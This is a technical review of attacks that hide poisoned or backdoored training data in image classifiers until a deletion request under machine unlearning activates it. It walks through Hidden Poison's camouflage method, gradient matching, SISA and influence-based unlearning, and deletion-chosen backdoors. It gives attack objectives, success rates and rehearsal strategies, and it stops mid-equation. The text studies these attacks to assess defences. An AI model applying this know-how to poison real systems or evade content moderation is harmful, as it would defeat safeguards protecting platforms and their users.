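# Malicious Unlearning Requests That Activate Backdoors and Hidden Poisoning

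## Unlearning, poisoning and backdoors: what the attack combines

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Interest in it comes largely from privacy law, which in several jurisdictions lets people demand the erasure of their data, and from the ability of models to memorise parts of their training data. In an attack that uses a malicious unlearning request, the attacker contributes harmful records to the training data along with others that cancel their effect, waits until the model is in use, and then asks the owner to delete the cancelling records, which allows the harmful ones to take effect.

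Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, introduced this camouflaged form of attack and illustrated it with content moderation. A social media platform trains a classifier to sort uploaded images into "safe" and "unsafe". An attacker wants one compromising picture of a politician to get past the filter, and wants this to happen shortly before an election. The attack takes four steps:

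1. **Plant.** The attacker uploads two small groups of doctored images. The poison samples teach the classifier to call the chosen picture safe, and the camouflage samples cancel that lesson.
2. **Train.** The platform trains on everything it has collected. The classifier still calls the picture unsafe, and its accuracy on other images looks normal.
3. **Request deletion.** The attacker asks the platform to delete the camouflage samples.
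4. **Exploit.** The platform removes their influence, which leaves the poison samples unopposed. The attacker posts the picture and the classifier lets it through.

The delay helps the attacker choose when the model misbehaves and avoid early detection. An ordinary poisoned model misbehaves as soon as it goes into service, and the attacker has little control over when that happens. Inspection after training can also expose an active attack before anyone has used the model, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give as the reason for building a dormant one in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*. While the camouflage samples are in place, the model makes no suspicious errors for that inspection to find.

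### What unlearning promises

Write $D$ for the training data and $F$ for the forget set, meaning the records that a deletion request names. Let Train be the procedure that turns a data set into a model. An unlearning method is then an operator $U$ that takes the trained model and the forget set (and, in some methods, the rest of the data) and returns a new model, with the aim that

$$U(\mathrm{Train}(D), F) \approx \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F).$$

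The right side is the model that the owner would have got by training from scratch on everything except $F$. The starting parameters and the order of the records are usually random, so two training runs on the same data give different models. The comparison therefore has to be between probability distributions over models. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) require the two distributions to be identical, which is the standard for exact unlearning.

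Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap. One common way to bound it comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a single record may affect a computation, and uses two small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(\mathrm{Train}(D),F) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F) \in T] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ in one of their experiments. At those values no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other, plus a margin of one percentage point.

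Work on large language models uses "unlearning" more loosely, often to mean training the model to refuse a question or avoid a topic. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for deletion of a precisely specified forget set, judged against a retrained model. They concede that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for models of that size.

Neither the exact nor the approximate definition requires the model trained on $D \setminus F$ to be good. If the attacker's poison samples are still in $D \setminus F$, the retrained model is poisoned, and a method that meets the definition perfectly must produce it. So the attack needs no bug in the unlearning algorithm. Di and colleagues tested mostly against retraining from scratch because faster methods are designed to approximate it, so an attack that works on retraining should also work on any method that approximates it well.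 They supported this conjecture with experiments on an approximate method.

### How owners carry out a deletion

Full retraining means discarding the model and training again without the forget set. It is exact by construction, but it requires a complete training run for every request, or for every batch if the owner lets requests accumulate.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. The owner splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on every prediction. Each record influences only one model, so deleting it requires retraining only that model. Within each shard, the owner adds the data slice by slice and saves the parameters before each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last state saved before the deleted record was added. SISA requires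 extra storage, and it loses accuracy on hard tasks because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 deletions from the Purchase data set and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from the SVHN image set. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a far harder image-classification task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and the right answer appeared among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. Transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data, reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points.

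These gains shrink as the number of deletions grows. Warnecke and colleagues calculated that about 150 random deletions are enough to affect all 20 shards. An attacker who asks for a few hundred planted records to be deleted in one request can therefore remove most of SISA's savings over full retraining.

Approximate methods leave the trained model in place and adjust its parameters. Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures the model's error, and it does so by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the loss gradient from the parameters. A first-order update does the reverse for the forget set:

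$$\theta' = \theta + \tau \sum_{z \in F} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on record $z$, and $\tau$ for a small constant, the unlearning rate. The computation needed for each gradient grows only linearly with the number of parameters. To choose $\tau$ well, however, the owner needs a separate measure of whether the records' influence is gone.

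A second-order update removes the need for that choice by rescaling the same gradient:

$$\theta' = \theta + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in F} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z,\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives an estimate of how far the best parameters would shift if the records were absent. Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function, so the method is also known as "influence-based unlearning". For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training records, building and inverting $H$ takes time of order $np^2 + p^3$ and storage of order $p^2$. A network with 1.8 million parameters, small by current standards, would need a matrix of more than three trillion entries, so owners of neural networks have to approximate. The formal guarantees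 cover only models with a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum), such as logistic regression, and so exclude deep networks.

Warnecke and colleagues timed these methods on a network of that size, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Full retraining took over 15 minutes, a first-order update about 10 seconds and an approximated second-order update 20.8 seconds. SISA saved no time because every shard was affected. The researchers corrected wrong labels rather than deleting records, and updated only the layers mainly responsible for the final prediction, so the timings are only a guide to the methods' relative speeds.

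Speed and access to data are both reasons to prefer an approximate method. Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, point out that full retraining, SISA and some Hessian-based methods need the original training data, while first-order methods can run on the forget set alone. A cloud provider that no longer holds the original data has to use something like a first-order method.

### Poisoning and backdoors

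Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. The attacker either tries to raise the model's overall error rate, which is called indiscriminate poisoning, or tries to cause an error on one input, like the politician's picture, without changing any other prediction, which is called targeted poisoning.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a visible sticker or a change too faint for a person to notice. The model assigns any image with the trigger to the class the attacker picked, and treats other images normally. In targeted poisoning, the attacker must know the target image before planting the poison, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose the image later but must be able to put the trigger on it.

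The simplest way to install a backdoor is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of many kinds and labels them all with a class of the attacker's choosing. If that class is "truck", the training data now contains cats labelled "truck", which a person checking the labels can catch. In a clean-label attack, every planted record has a label that looks correct to a human inspector. To install a backdoor this way, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that really do show trucks and leaves their labels alone. In a clean-label targeted attack, the attacker makes small changes to the pixels. Di and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, which leaves the picture almost indistinguishable from the original but changes what the model learns from it. They admit that "clean-label" is subjective, since it depends on what an inspector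 would find suspicious.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two rates. Benign accuracy (BA) is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's class is again "truck". If the model classifies 9,300 of these images correctly, BA is 93 per cent. To measure ASR, the tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 images of other classes and counts how many the model classifies as trucks. A count of 180 gives an ASR of 2 per cent, and a count of 8,550 gives 95 per cent. The tester excludes real trucks because a correct answer would look like a successful attack. A low ASR need not mean that a backdoor is present, since even a clean model mistakes a few vans for trucks.

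A backdoor attacker usually wants both BA and ASR to be high as soon as training ends. In Huang and colleagues' formulation of an attack activated by a deletion, BA should be high throughout, while ASR should stay as low as possible before the deletion and jump afterwards. Evaluating such an attack therefore requires measuring ASR both before and after the deletion. If ASR was already 40 per cent before the request, the backdoor was not well hidden.

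### What the attacker wants, holds and knows

Published attacks make very different assumptions, and we may learn little about a real service from a result that depends on generous ones. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) separates three roles: contributing data, requesting deletions and querying the finished model. The attack on the moderation filter requires the same person, or people who cooperate, to contribute data and request deletions. A backdoor also requires someone to query the model with the triggered input.

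The attacker may want to cause one chosen error, a backdoor, a general loss of accuracy, or extra computation. Attacks that only add computation leave the model's predictions alone. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked an unlearning method for linear models that makes fast influence-based updates, tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error, and retrains from scratch once the bound passes a threshold. They planted slightly altered records whose deletion inflates the bound. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the owner could normally process about 132 deletions before retraining, but only about 8 with the planted records. Across four data sets, the attack cut the number of deletions before retraining by 67 to 94 per cent, with almost no change in the initial model's accuracy. The experiments covered only logistic regression, and methods whose running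 time does not depend on the data are immune to this slowdown.

Attackers can also use deletion requests to violate privacy, which is a separate subject. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire data set through deletions, even when the owner's unlearning method exactly matches retraining without the deleted records.

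The amount of training data the attacker supplies matters for all of these goals. Di and colleagues require the poison and camouflage sets each to be much smaller than the clean data. Huang and colleagues report results with poisoning samples at 2 per cent of the training set. That share is 1,000 uploads for a benchmark of 50,000 images, which one person with several accounts could manage, but 20 million for a dataset of a billion images. It therefore matters whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of records, and experiments on small benchmarks alone cannot settle this.

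An attacker with white-box access knows the model, its parameters and its training data. A grey-box attacker knows some of these, and a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. The main attack of Di and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture and can compute gradients on a trained model. Huang and colleagues treat the victim as a black box and craft their records on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker builds from similar data.

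Surrogate data can serve an attacker nearly as well as the owner's training data. When Marchant and colleagues substituted other data of the same kind, full retraining on the handwritten-digit set MNIST came after 19.0 deletions instead of 18.5. They tested a linear model whose design the attacker knew, so the finding may not extend to deep networks. The attacker may also not know the unlearning method. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker rehearses both training and unlearning on surrogates beforehand, and they report that the backdoor activated under several unlearning algorithms.

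Whether an attacker can choose the labels depends on how the owner collects data. An attacker can submit any label if users tag their own uploads, but is limited to a clean-label attack if the owner's staff do the labelling. Zhao and colleagues add that a wrong label risks exposing the attacker both when the owner inspects incoming data and when somebody verifies the deletion request.

They are just as strict about which records a request may name, allowing only those that the attacker submitted and that were used in training. In *UBA-Inf* and *Hidden Poison*, the attacker also asks for the deletion of records planted as camouflage. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), however, the forget set consists of clean records from any class except the attacker's target. Zhao and colleagues object that a real service would accept requests only for the requester's own data. This objection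 is fair for a service that ties every record to an account, but it is weaker if the attacker also uploaded the clean records.

### Genuine and invented forget sets

Liu and colleagues call a malicious request "preconditioned" if the attacker prepared the training data beforehand and "direct" if not. For an owner deciding whether to grant a request, it is more useful to classify attacks by the contents of the forget set. By that test, an attack is preconditioned if the forget set consists of records that really were in the training data, often planted for the purpose, and direct if it consists of altered or invented records on which the model never trained. The two criteria usually agree, but they differ when an attacker plants nothing and picks a damaging combination of genuine records to delete. That attack is direct by Liu and colleagues' definition but preconditioned by the contents of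 the forget set.

One direct attack in the survey exploits the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs it assigns to different classes. The attacker queries the model, slightly alters some records so that unlearning them would damage the model, and requests their deletion. The update moves the boundary closer to data that should have stayed on one side of it, and the model begins to misclassify that data. An attacker with access to some of the training data can also move the boundary across chosen inputs.

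Whether such an attack works depends on the owner's unlearning method. A first-order update computes a gradient from whatever records the owner supplies, so even a record the model never trained on can change it. Under full retraining or SISA, an invented record has no effect because the training data contains no such record to remove.

Direct attacks also have a fairly simple remedy. The owner can keep a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every training record and refuse any request whose records match none of the hashes. Preconditioned requests pass this check because the camouflage samples were in the training data. In attacks like the one on the moderation filter, the person who asks for the samples to be deleted also supplied them.

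## Planted images that cause one chosen error after retraining

Di and colleagues first posted *Hidden Poison* in December 2022 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. They credit the slowdown attack by Marchant and colleagues as their motivation, but their attacker wants to cause one wrong prediction rather than waste computation. Unlike a defender, who can throw out any poisoned records they find, the attacker has to leave the poison in the training data and neutralise it only by adding more records.

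### Three training sets and one target

The protocol involves three training sets and a single target image that appears in none of them.

| Training set | Contents | Intended prediction on the target |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{cl}$ | clean records | correct class |
| $S_{cp}$ | clean records and poison samples | attacker's class |
| $S_{cpc}$ | clean records, poison samples and camouflage samples | correct class |

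The owner first trains on $S_{cpc}$ and, after the deletion request, retrains from scratch on $S_{cp}$. The owner never trains on $S_{cl}$ alone, which the researchers use only as a reference. Models trained on each of the three sets should have about the same accuracy on other images.

The attack can fail in two ways. If the model trained on $S_{cp}$ still classifies the target correctly, the poison was too weak. If the model trained on $S_{cpc}$ already misclassifies the target, the camouflage was too weak, and the attacker can't choose when the error appears. Di and colleagues count camouflaging as successful only among the trials in which poisoning succeeded. The whole attack's success rate is therefore the product of the poisoning and camouflaging rates, and it can be much lower than either.

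### Cancelling a record with its opposite label

The simplest camouflage is a copy of each poison sample with the opposite label. Suppose there are two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, and the model gives each input $x$ a score $f(x,\theta)$ whose sign decides the class. Under a linear loss, a record with label $y$ contributes $-y f(x,\theta)$ to the total. A poison sample and its flipped copy together contribute

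$$-y f(x,\theta) + y f(x,\theta) = 0.$$

This holds for every value of the parameters $\theta$, so the gradients cancel too. Training on $S_{cpc}$ is then equivalent to training on $S_{cl}$.

A small example shows what remains after the deletion. Each input is a single number $x$, and the model's score is $wx + b$. A linear loss has no minimum by itself, so we add a penalty of $(w^2+b^2)/2$. The best parameters are then $w = \sum y_i x_i$ and $b = \sum y_i$. The clean data are 2 and 3 with label $+1$, and $-2$ and $-3$ with label $-1$. The target is 0.5, whose correct class is $+1$. The attacker adds two samples with input 9, a poison sample labeled $-1$ and a camouflage sample labeled $+1$.

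| Training set | $w$ | $b$ | Score of the target | Scores of $-3$, $-2$, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0 | 5 | $-30$, $-20$, 20, 30 |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | 10 | 0 | 5 | $-30$, $-20$, 20, 30 |
| Clean and poison, after the deletion | 1 | $-1$ | $-0.5$ | $-4$, $-3$, 1, 2 |

Before the deletion, the model is identical to one trained on clean data, so no test of its predictions could reveal the attack. After the deletion, the target's score is negative and the model misclassifies it, but still classifies all four clean points correctly.

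Practical classifiers use other losses, and with these the cancellation is only partial. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that in its linear form separates two classes with a flat boundary, uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-yf)$. A poison sample and its flipped copy together contribute $\max(0,1-f)+\max(0,1+f)$. This sum equals 2 while the score $f$ is between $-1$ and 1, so the pair has no effect on training there. Outside that range, the sum grows with the size of the score, so the pair pulls the score back towards zero.

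Di and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of label flipping. It works only on tasks with two classes. One image in every planted pair carries a wrong label that a human inspector could notice, and the owner can defeat the method by removing every image that appears with both labels.

### Cancelling with correct labels

Their main method works with many classes and keeps every label correct. It builds on gradient matching, a poisoning technique that Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) designed in *Witches' Brew* for networks trained from scratch. An attacker with no constraints could add the target image to the training data under the wrong label, and the network would learn that label. Gradient matching imitates the effect of that mislabelled record by making small changes to correctly labelled images. During training, the changed images push the parameters in the direction in which the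 mislabelled target would have pushed them.

For an image $x$ with label $y$, write the loss as $\ell(x,y,\theta)$. The attacker looks for pixel changes $\Delta_i$ that make the following quantity small:

$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{\mathrm{tar}},y,\theta),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i,\theta)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. To make poison samples, the attacker starts from images of the wrong class, sets $y$ to that class, and computes the gradients on a model trained on clean data. To make camouflage samples, the attacker starts from images of the target's own class, sets $y$ to that class, and computes the gradients on a model trained on clean data and poison. In one trial, the target was a photograph of a deer. The poison samples were pictures of birds labelled "bird", altered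 to make the model classify that one photograph as a bird, and the camouflage samples were pictures of deer labelled "deer", altered to restore the correct prediction.

Perfect cancellation would require the gradients to match at every parameter value the model passes through in training, which is infeasible. The attacker instead matches them at one value and relies on the match persisting. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step on the poisoned data also lowers the loss for the attacker's label. The theorem assumes that the gradients stay aligned and doesn't prove it, but they measured the alignment on an 18-layer network. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas training on clean data soon pushed the prediction away from the attacker's label.

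Camouflage made this way is much less complete than in the numerical example. It only has to keep the target on the correct side of the decision boundary, not return the model to its clean state. Zhao and colleagues later used the same opposition between gradients in their clean-label backdoor.

### How often the attack worked

In their first experiments, Di and colleagues used a linear SVM and merged the CIFAR-10 images into two classes, animals and machines. The poison made up 0.2 per cent of the training data, or about 100 images. The last column of the table below is the product of the two success rates, which come from about ten trials per row.

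| Camouflage method | Largest pixel change | Camouflage share | Poisoning worked | Camouflaging worked | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 8 | 0.2% | 70% | 71.5% | 50% |
| Label flipping | 16 | 0.2% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 0.4% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 0.4% | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy on other images stayed within about a tenth of a percentage point of the clean model's 81.63 per cent. Label flipping would have hidden every poison if the loss were truly linear, so its failures show how much the hinge loss matters. Gradient matching did better, but it also used twice as many camouflage images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra images.

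The main experiments used all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and six standard neural networks for image recognition, from the VGG, ResNet and MobileNet families. Poison and camouflage each made up 0.6 per cent of the data, or about 300 images, and each network went through five trials. The results below are converted from percentages into counts.

| Network | Poisoning worked | Camouflaging worked | Whole attack |
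|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Di and colleagues write in their summary that camouflaging worked at least 70 per cent of the time on the first four networks and about 30 per cent of the time on the other two. But their detailed results show a rate of only 50 per cent for ResNet-34, one of the first four. ResNet-34 had four eligible trials, so success on one more image would have raised its rate to 75 per cent. Across all six networks, the poison worked in 24 of 30 trials and the whole attack worked in 14.

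These numbers are too small to rank the networks. With three successes in four trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. Success rates also vary widely elsewhere in *Hidden Poison*. With 1 per cent poison and 1 per cent camouflage on ResNet-18, camouflaging worked 80 per cent of the time in one set of trials and 20 per cent in another set that used different target images. When the owner collected only part of the planted data, poisoning worked in 60 per cent of trials with a tenth of the planted images missing and in 100 per cent with three tenths missing. Losing images should hardly help the attacker, so most of that difference must be noise. Most experiments in the paper used between 3 and 10 random seeds, so the evidence that such attacks are possible is much stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate.

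In several experiments, stronger poison was harder to hide. For the SVM with gradient matching, allowing larger pixel changes raised the poisoning rate from 70 to 100 per cent but cut the camouflaging rate from 100 to 70 per cent. On ResNet-18, with camouflage fixed at 1 per cent of the data, raising the poison from 1 to 1.5 per cent cut the camouflaging rate from 80 to 20 per cent. With the poison held at 1 per cent, reducing the camouflage to 0.5 per cent cut the camouflaging rate to 40 per cent, while increasing the camouflage to 1.5 per cent brought no improvement. An attacker seems to need about as much camouflage as poison.

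Data augmentation fits the same pattern. Many owners train on randomly flipped or rotated copies of their images, which makes a model less sensitive to the exact pixels. On ResNet-18, flips and small rotations lowered the poisoning rate from 100 to 60 per cent but raised the camouflaging rate from 20 to 100 per cent. As a result, the whole attack worked more often with augmentation (60 per cent) than without it (20 per cent). An owner who relies on augmentation to weaken poisoned data may in this case help conceal it.

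Di and colleagues also attacked models for Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 900 larger images per class. Imagewoof contains only dog breeds and is the harder of the two.

| Data set and network | Poison and camouflage, each | Poisoning worked | Camouflaging worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, VGG-16 | 6.3% | 25% | 100% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 6.3% | 40% | 50% |
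| Imagewoof, ResNet-18 | 6.6% | 50% | 75% |

The paper reports five seeds for these experiments, but five yes-or-no trials cannot produce a rate of 25 or 50 per cent, so the number of trials behind each row is unclear. The planted images together made up about 13 per cent of the training set, and accuracy changed by up to 7 percentage points, which an owner could notice.

In all their experiments, Di and colleagues altered records already in the training set, although their threat model has the attacker adding new ones. They did this for convenience and expect no qualitative difference. That seems reasonable when the altered records make up 0.6 per cent of the data. At 13 per cent, altering records also removes many clean images from the training set, which would not happen if a real attacker uploaded new pictures.

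The poisoned share of the training set differs by a factor of ten between these two experiments, but the numbers of poison images are fairly close, at about 300 on CIFAR-10 and about 600 on Imagenette. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05 per cent of the full ImageNet training set, or more than 500 of over a million images, and made a ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80 per cent of the time. This suggests that the number of planted images matters more than their share. If so, one person could poison much larger data sets. This is only weak evidence, because the experiments differ in image size, allowed pixel change and success rate, and the ImageNet attack used no camouflage.

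A single set of planted images can also be used against several targets, but it works less often as targets are added. When Di and colleagues kept poison and camouflage at 1 per cent each, the poisoning rate was 70 per cent for two targets, 36 per cent for five and 21 per cent for ten. The camouflaging rate fell from 40 per cent for two targets to 15 per cent for ten.

### Does the attack depend on full retraining?

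The owner retrained the model from scratch in nearly all of these experiments. Di and colleagues expect the attack to also work with any method that closely approximates retraining.

For a method with a formal guarantee, the argument can be made exact. Suppose that retraining on the remaining data produces a model that misclassifies the target with probability $p$. The two-sided bound from differential privacy, with its parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, then implies

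$$\Pr[\text{the unlearned model misclassifies the target}] \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(p-\delta).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $p = 0.8$, the right side is about 0.71. A method with this guarantee cannot protect the owner much better than retraining does, and a tighter guarantee allows even less improvement.

However, the guarantee has to cover the request. The definition of unlearning in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) includes a maximum number of deletions, and an attacker who asks for several hundred at once may exceed it. The guarantees of the influence-based methods do not apply to deep networks, so whether a given method imitates retraining there has to be tested. There is reason to doubt that it will. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proved limits on how closely a method that receives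 only the model and the forget set can match retraining, and *MUBox* (2025) found that the removal of poisoned data varied widely with the attack and its setting.

The argument is also about unlearning and retraining under the same training procedure. This matters for SISA, an exact method that splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. Unlearning with SISA matches retraining a SISA system, not retraining a single network on all the data. If 300 poison images are spread evenly over 20 shards, each model trains on only 15 of them. An attack that succeeds against a single network might therefore fail against SISA, and experiments on single networks cannot rule this out. Di and colleagues did not test SISA because they lacked the computing resources.

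The one approximate method they did test was amnesiac unlearning, which Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, devised for neural networks. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of records that each produce one update to the parameters. The owner stores every update along with a list of the records in its batch. To delete a record, the owner subtracts the updates from all batches that contained it:

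$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b\,\in\,B_F}\Delta_b,$$

where $B_F$ is the set of batches with at least one deleted record and $\Delta_b$ is the update from batch $b$. A short round of further training on the remaining data can then repair the lost accuracy.

Graves and colleagues explain why the resulting model differs from a retrained one. Suppose the model trains on batches A, B and C in that order, and the owner later subtracts the update from B. The update from C remains, even though the owner computed it from parameters that B had changed. The discrepancy is small if the owner removes few batches. In their tests, accuracy held up when the owner removed no more than about 1 per cent of the batches, and fell quickly beyond that.

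Di and colleagues say the method works especially well when the forget set is about 1 to 2 per cent of the training data, as it was in their experiments. But with batches of 100, the size they used in their ordinary training, a random 1 per cent of the records would appear in $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent, of the batches, so the owner would be undoing most of the training.

This may explain the results. Poisoning succeeded in two of five trials, and camouflaging succeeded in both of those. Under full retraining on ResNet-18, poisoning at the same 1 per cent budget had succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 91.3 per cent for a clean model but only about 76 per cent after the deletion, so many owners would refuse to deploy the updated model. Di and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective, which is a generous reading of two successes on a badly damaged model.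 The further training could also have activated the attack by itself, since it used data that still contained the poison but not the camouflage.

The premise about retraining has stronger support. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) studied owners who want to remove a backdoor but have found only part of the poison. Full retraining without the poison they had found repaired 40.68 per cent of the damage, because the new model learned the same behaviour from the undiscovered samples. A method designed to go beyond the given forget set repaired 93.72 per cent. An owner may therefore be safer with a method that deliberately aims for a different result from retraining, but such a method no longer meets the usual definition of unlearning.

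### Gradient access and rehearsal

The attack in *Hidden Poison* requires the attacker to know the model's architecture and compute gradients on a trained copy. Few outsiders can do either for a commercial model, and Di and colleagues state that their attack is not black-box.

A substitute model can partly make up for the access the attacker lacks. Gradient matching needs only one set of trained parameters and the images the attacker intends to alter, and Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet with publicly available pretrained models in under four hours on one graphics processor. Camouflage is harder because the attacker has to compute its gradients on a model trained on the poison. Nobody else will have published such a model, so the attacker has to train one on the owner's data or similar data.

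The substitute works best when it resembles the owner's network. When Geiping and colleagues made poison samples for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18, the samples fooled 45 per cent of ResNet-18 models, 36 per cent of MobileNetV2 models and 8 per cent of VGG-11 models. Making the samples on a mixture of all three designs raised the figure for VGG-11 to 35 per cent. They also uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. The attacker's class was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs, but was the first guess only once. Di and colleagues report that the full camouflaged attack also transfers between networks, based on three trials per pair.

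An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by rehearsing the whole sequence offline, trying again with a different random seed after each failure, and planting only a set of images that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. Making each set of images took about 1.5 hours with unoptimised code, and each training run took about 45 minutes. A rehearsal with two sets and two runs would therefore take around 4.5 hours, and ten rehearsals would take less than two days.

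The calculation is too optimistic for an attacker who has a particular picture in mind. In the experiments, each seed set the target image as well as the classes and the starting images, so a success rate of 20 per cent means that the attack worked on one target in five, not on one attempt in five against a fixed target. Someone who wants to get a specific photograph of a politician past a filter cannot switch to an easier one. Fresh starting images may help, but every attempt may fail on some targets, perhaps because the model classifies them very confidently. The independence assumption fails for those targets, and ten attempts may do no better than one. The calculation better fits an attacker who would accept any of several embarrassing pictures.

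An attack that works in rehearsal must also work on the owner's machines, where the initial parameters and the order of the data will differ. The evidence suggests that the poison usually works despite these differences. Geiping and colleagues tested each set of poison images on eight newly initialised models and recorded an average success rate of 90 per cent on ResNet-18. The camouflage must work under the same conditions, and it was less reliable than the poison in the network experiments.

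Di and colleagues note that a defence published after the first version of their paper may stop poison made by gradient matching, but they say another poisoning technique could replace it. They tried one called Bullseye Polytope, which alters images until the network's internal representation of them resembles its representation of the target. Poisoning worked in nine of ten trials, and camouflaging worked in 67 to 78 per cent of the successful ones. The owner in that test retrained only the final layer of an existing network, which is easier to attack than training from scratch. Later attacks such as *ReVeil* (2025) need no access to the owner's model.

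## Creating a backdoor by choosing what to delete

An attacker who uploads doctored records risks having them discovered. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (AAAI 2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that wrote the survey of unlearning threats, asked whether deletion alone could create a backdoor in a model trained on clean data. Their attacker contributes ordinary, correctly labelled records and later asks the owner to delete some of them. Inspecting the training data cannot expose this attacker because the data is clean. Checking the request against stored hashes doesn't help either, since every record in it is genuine. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a variant in which the attacker first plants a weak backdoor and then uses deletions to strengthen it.

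### An attack that plants nothing

No training image carries a trigger, so the attacker has to find a pattern that the model will respond to after the deletion. Because that pattern depends on which records the owner deletes, the attacker chooses the trigger and the forget set together.

Let $\omega_j$ be 1 if the attacker asks for record $j$ to be deleted and 0 otherwise. Write $\Delta$ for the trigger, $y_t$ for the attacker's class and $\theta'$ for the parameters after unlearning. The attacker tries to minimise

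$$\alpha\sum_k \ell(x_k,y_k,\theta')+\beta\sum_k \ell(x_k+\Delta,\,y_t,\theta')+\gamma\sum_j\omega_j,$$

where the images $x_k$ are a test set of the attacker's own. The first term is small when the updated model classifies ordinary images correctly, and the second is small when it assigns triggered images to the attacker's class. The third counts the deleted records, because a very large request might look suspicious. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between these aims, and a separate cap on the change to each pixel keeps the trigger faint.

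An attacker with 5,000 records has $2^{5000}$ possible forget sets and cannot try them all. Gradient methods don't apply directly because each $\omega_j$ must be either 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues therefore let $\omega_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, treating it as the probability of choosing that record, and replaced the count with a smooth approximation. They alternated between improving the trigger and improving the $\omega_j$, then requested the deletion of every record whose $\omega_j$ was above 0.5.

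It is easiest to see why some records are worth deleting with the first-order method, which adds up the gradients of the deleted records. Suppose each gradient counts in proportion to $\omega_j$, and let $A$ be the loss on triggered images, the second sum in the formula. Then

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial\omega_j}=\tau\,\nabla_\theta A(\theta')\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_j,y_j,\theta),$$

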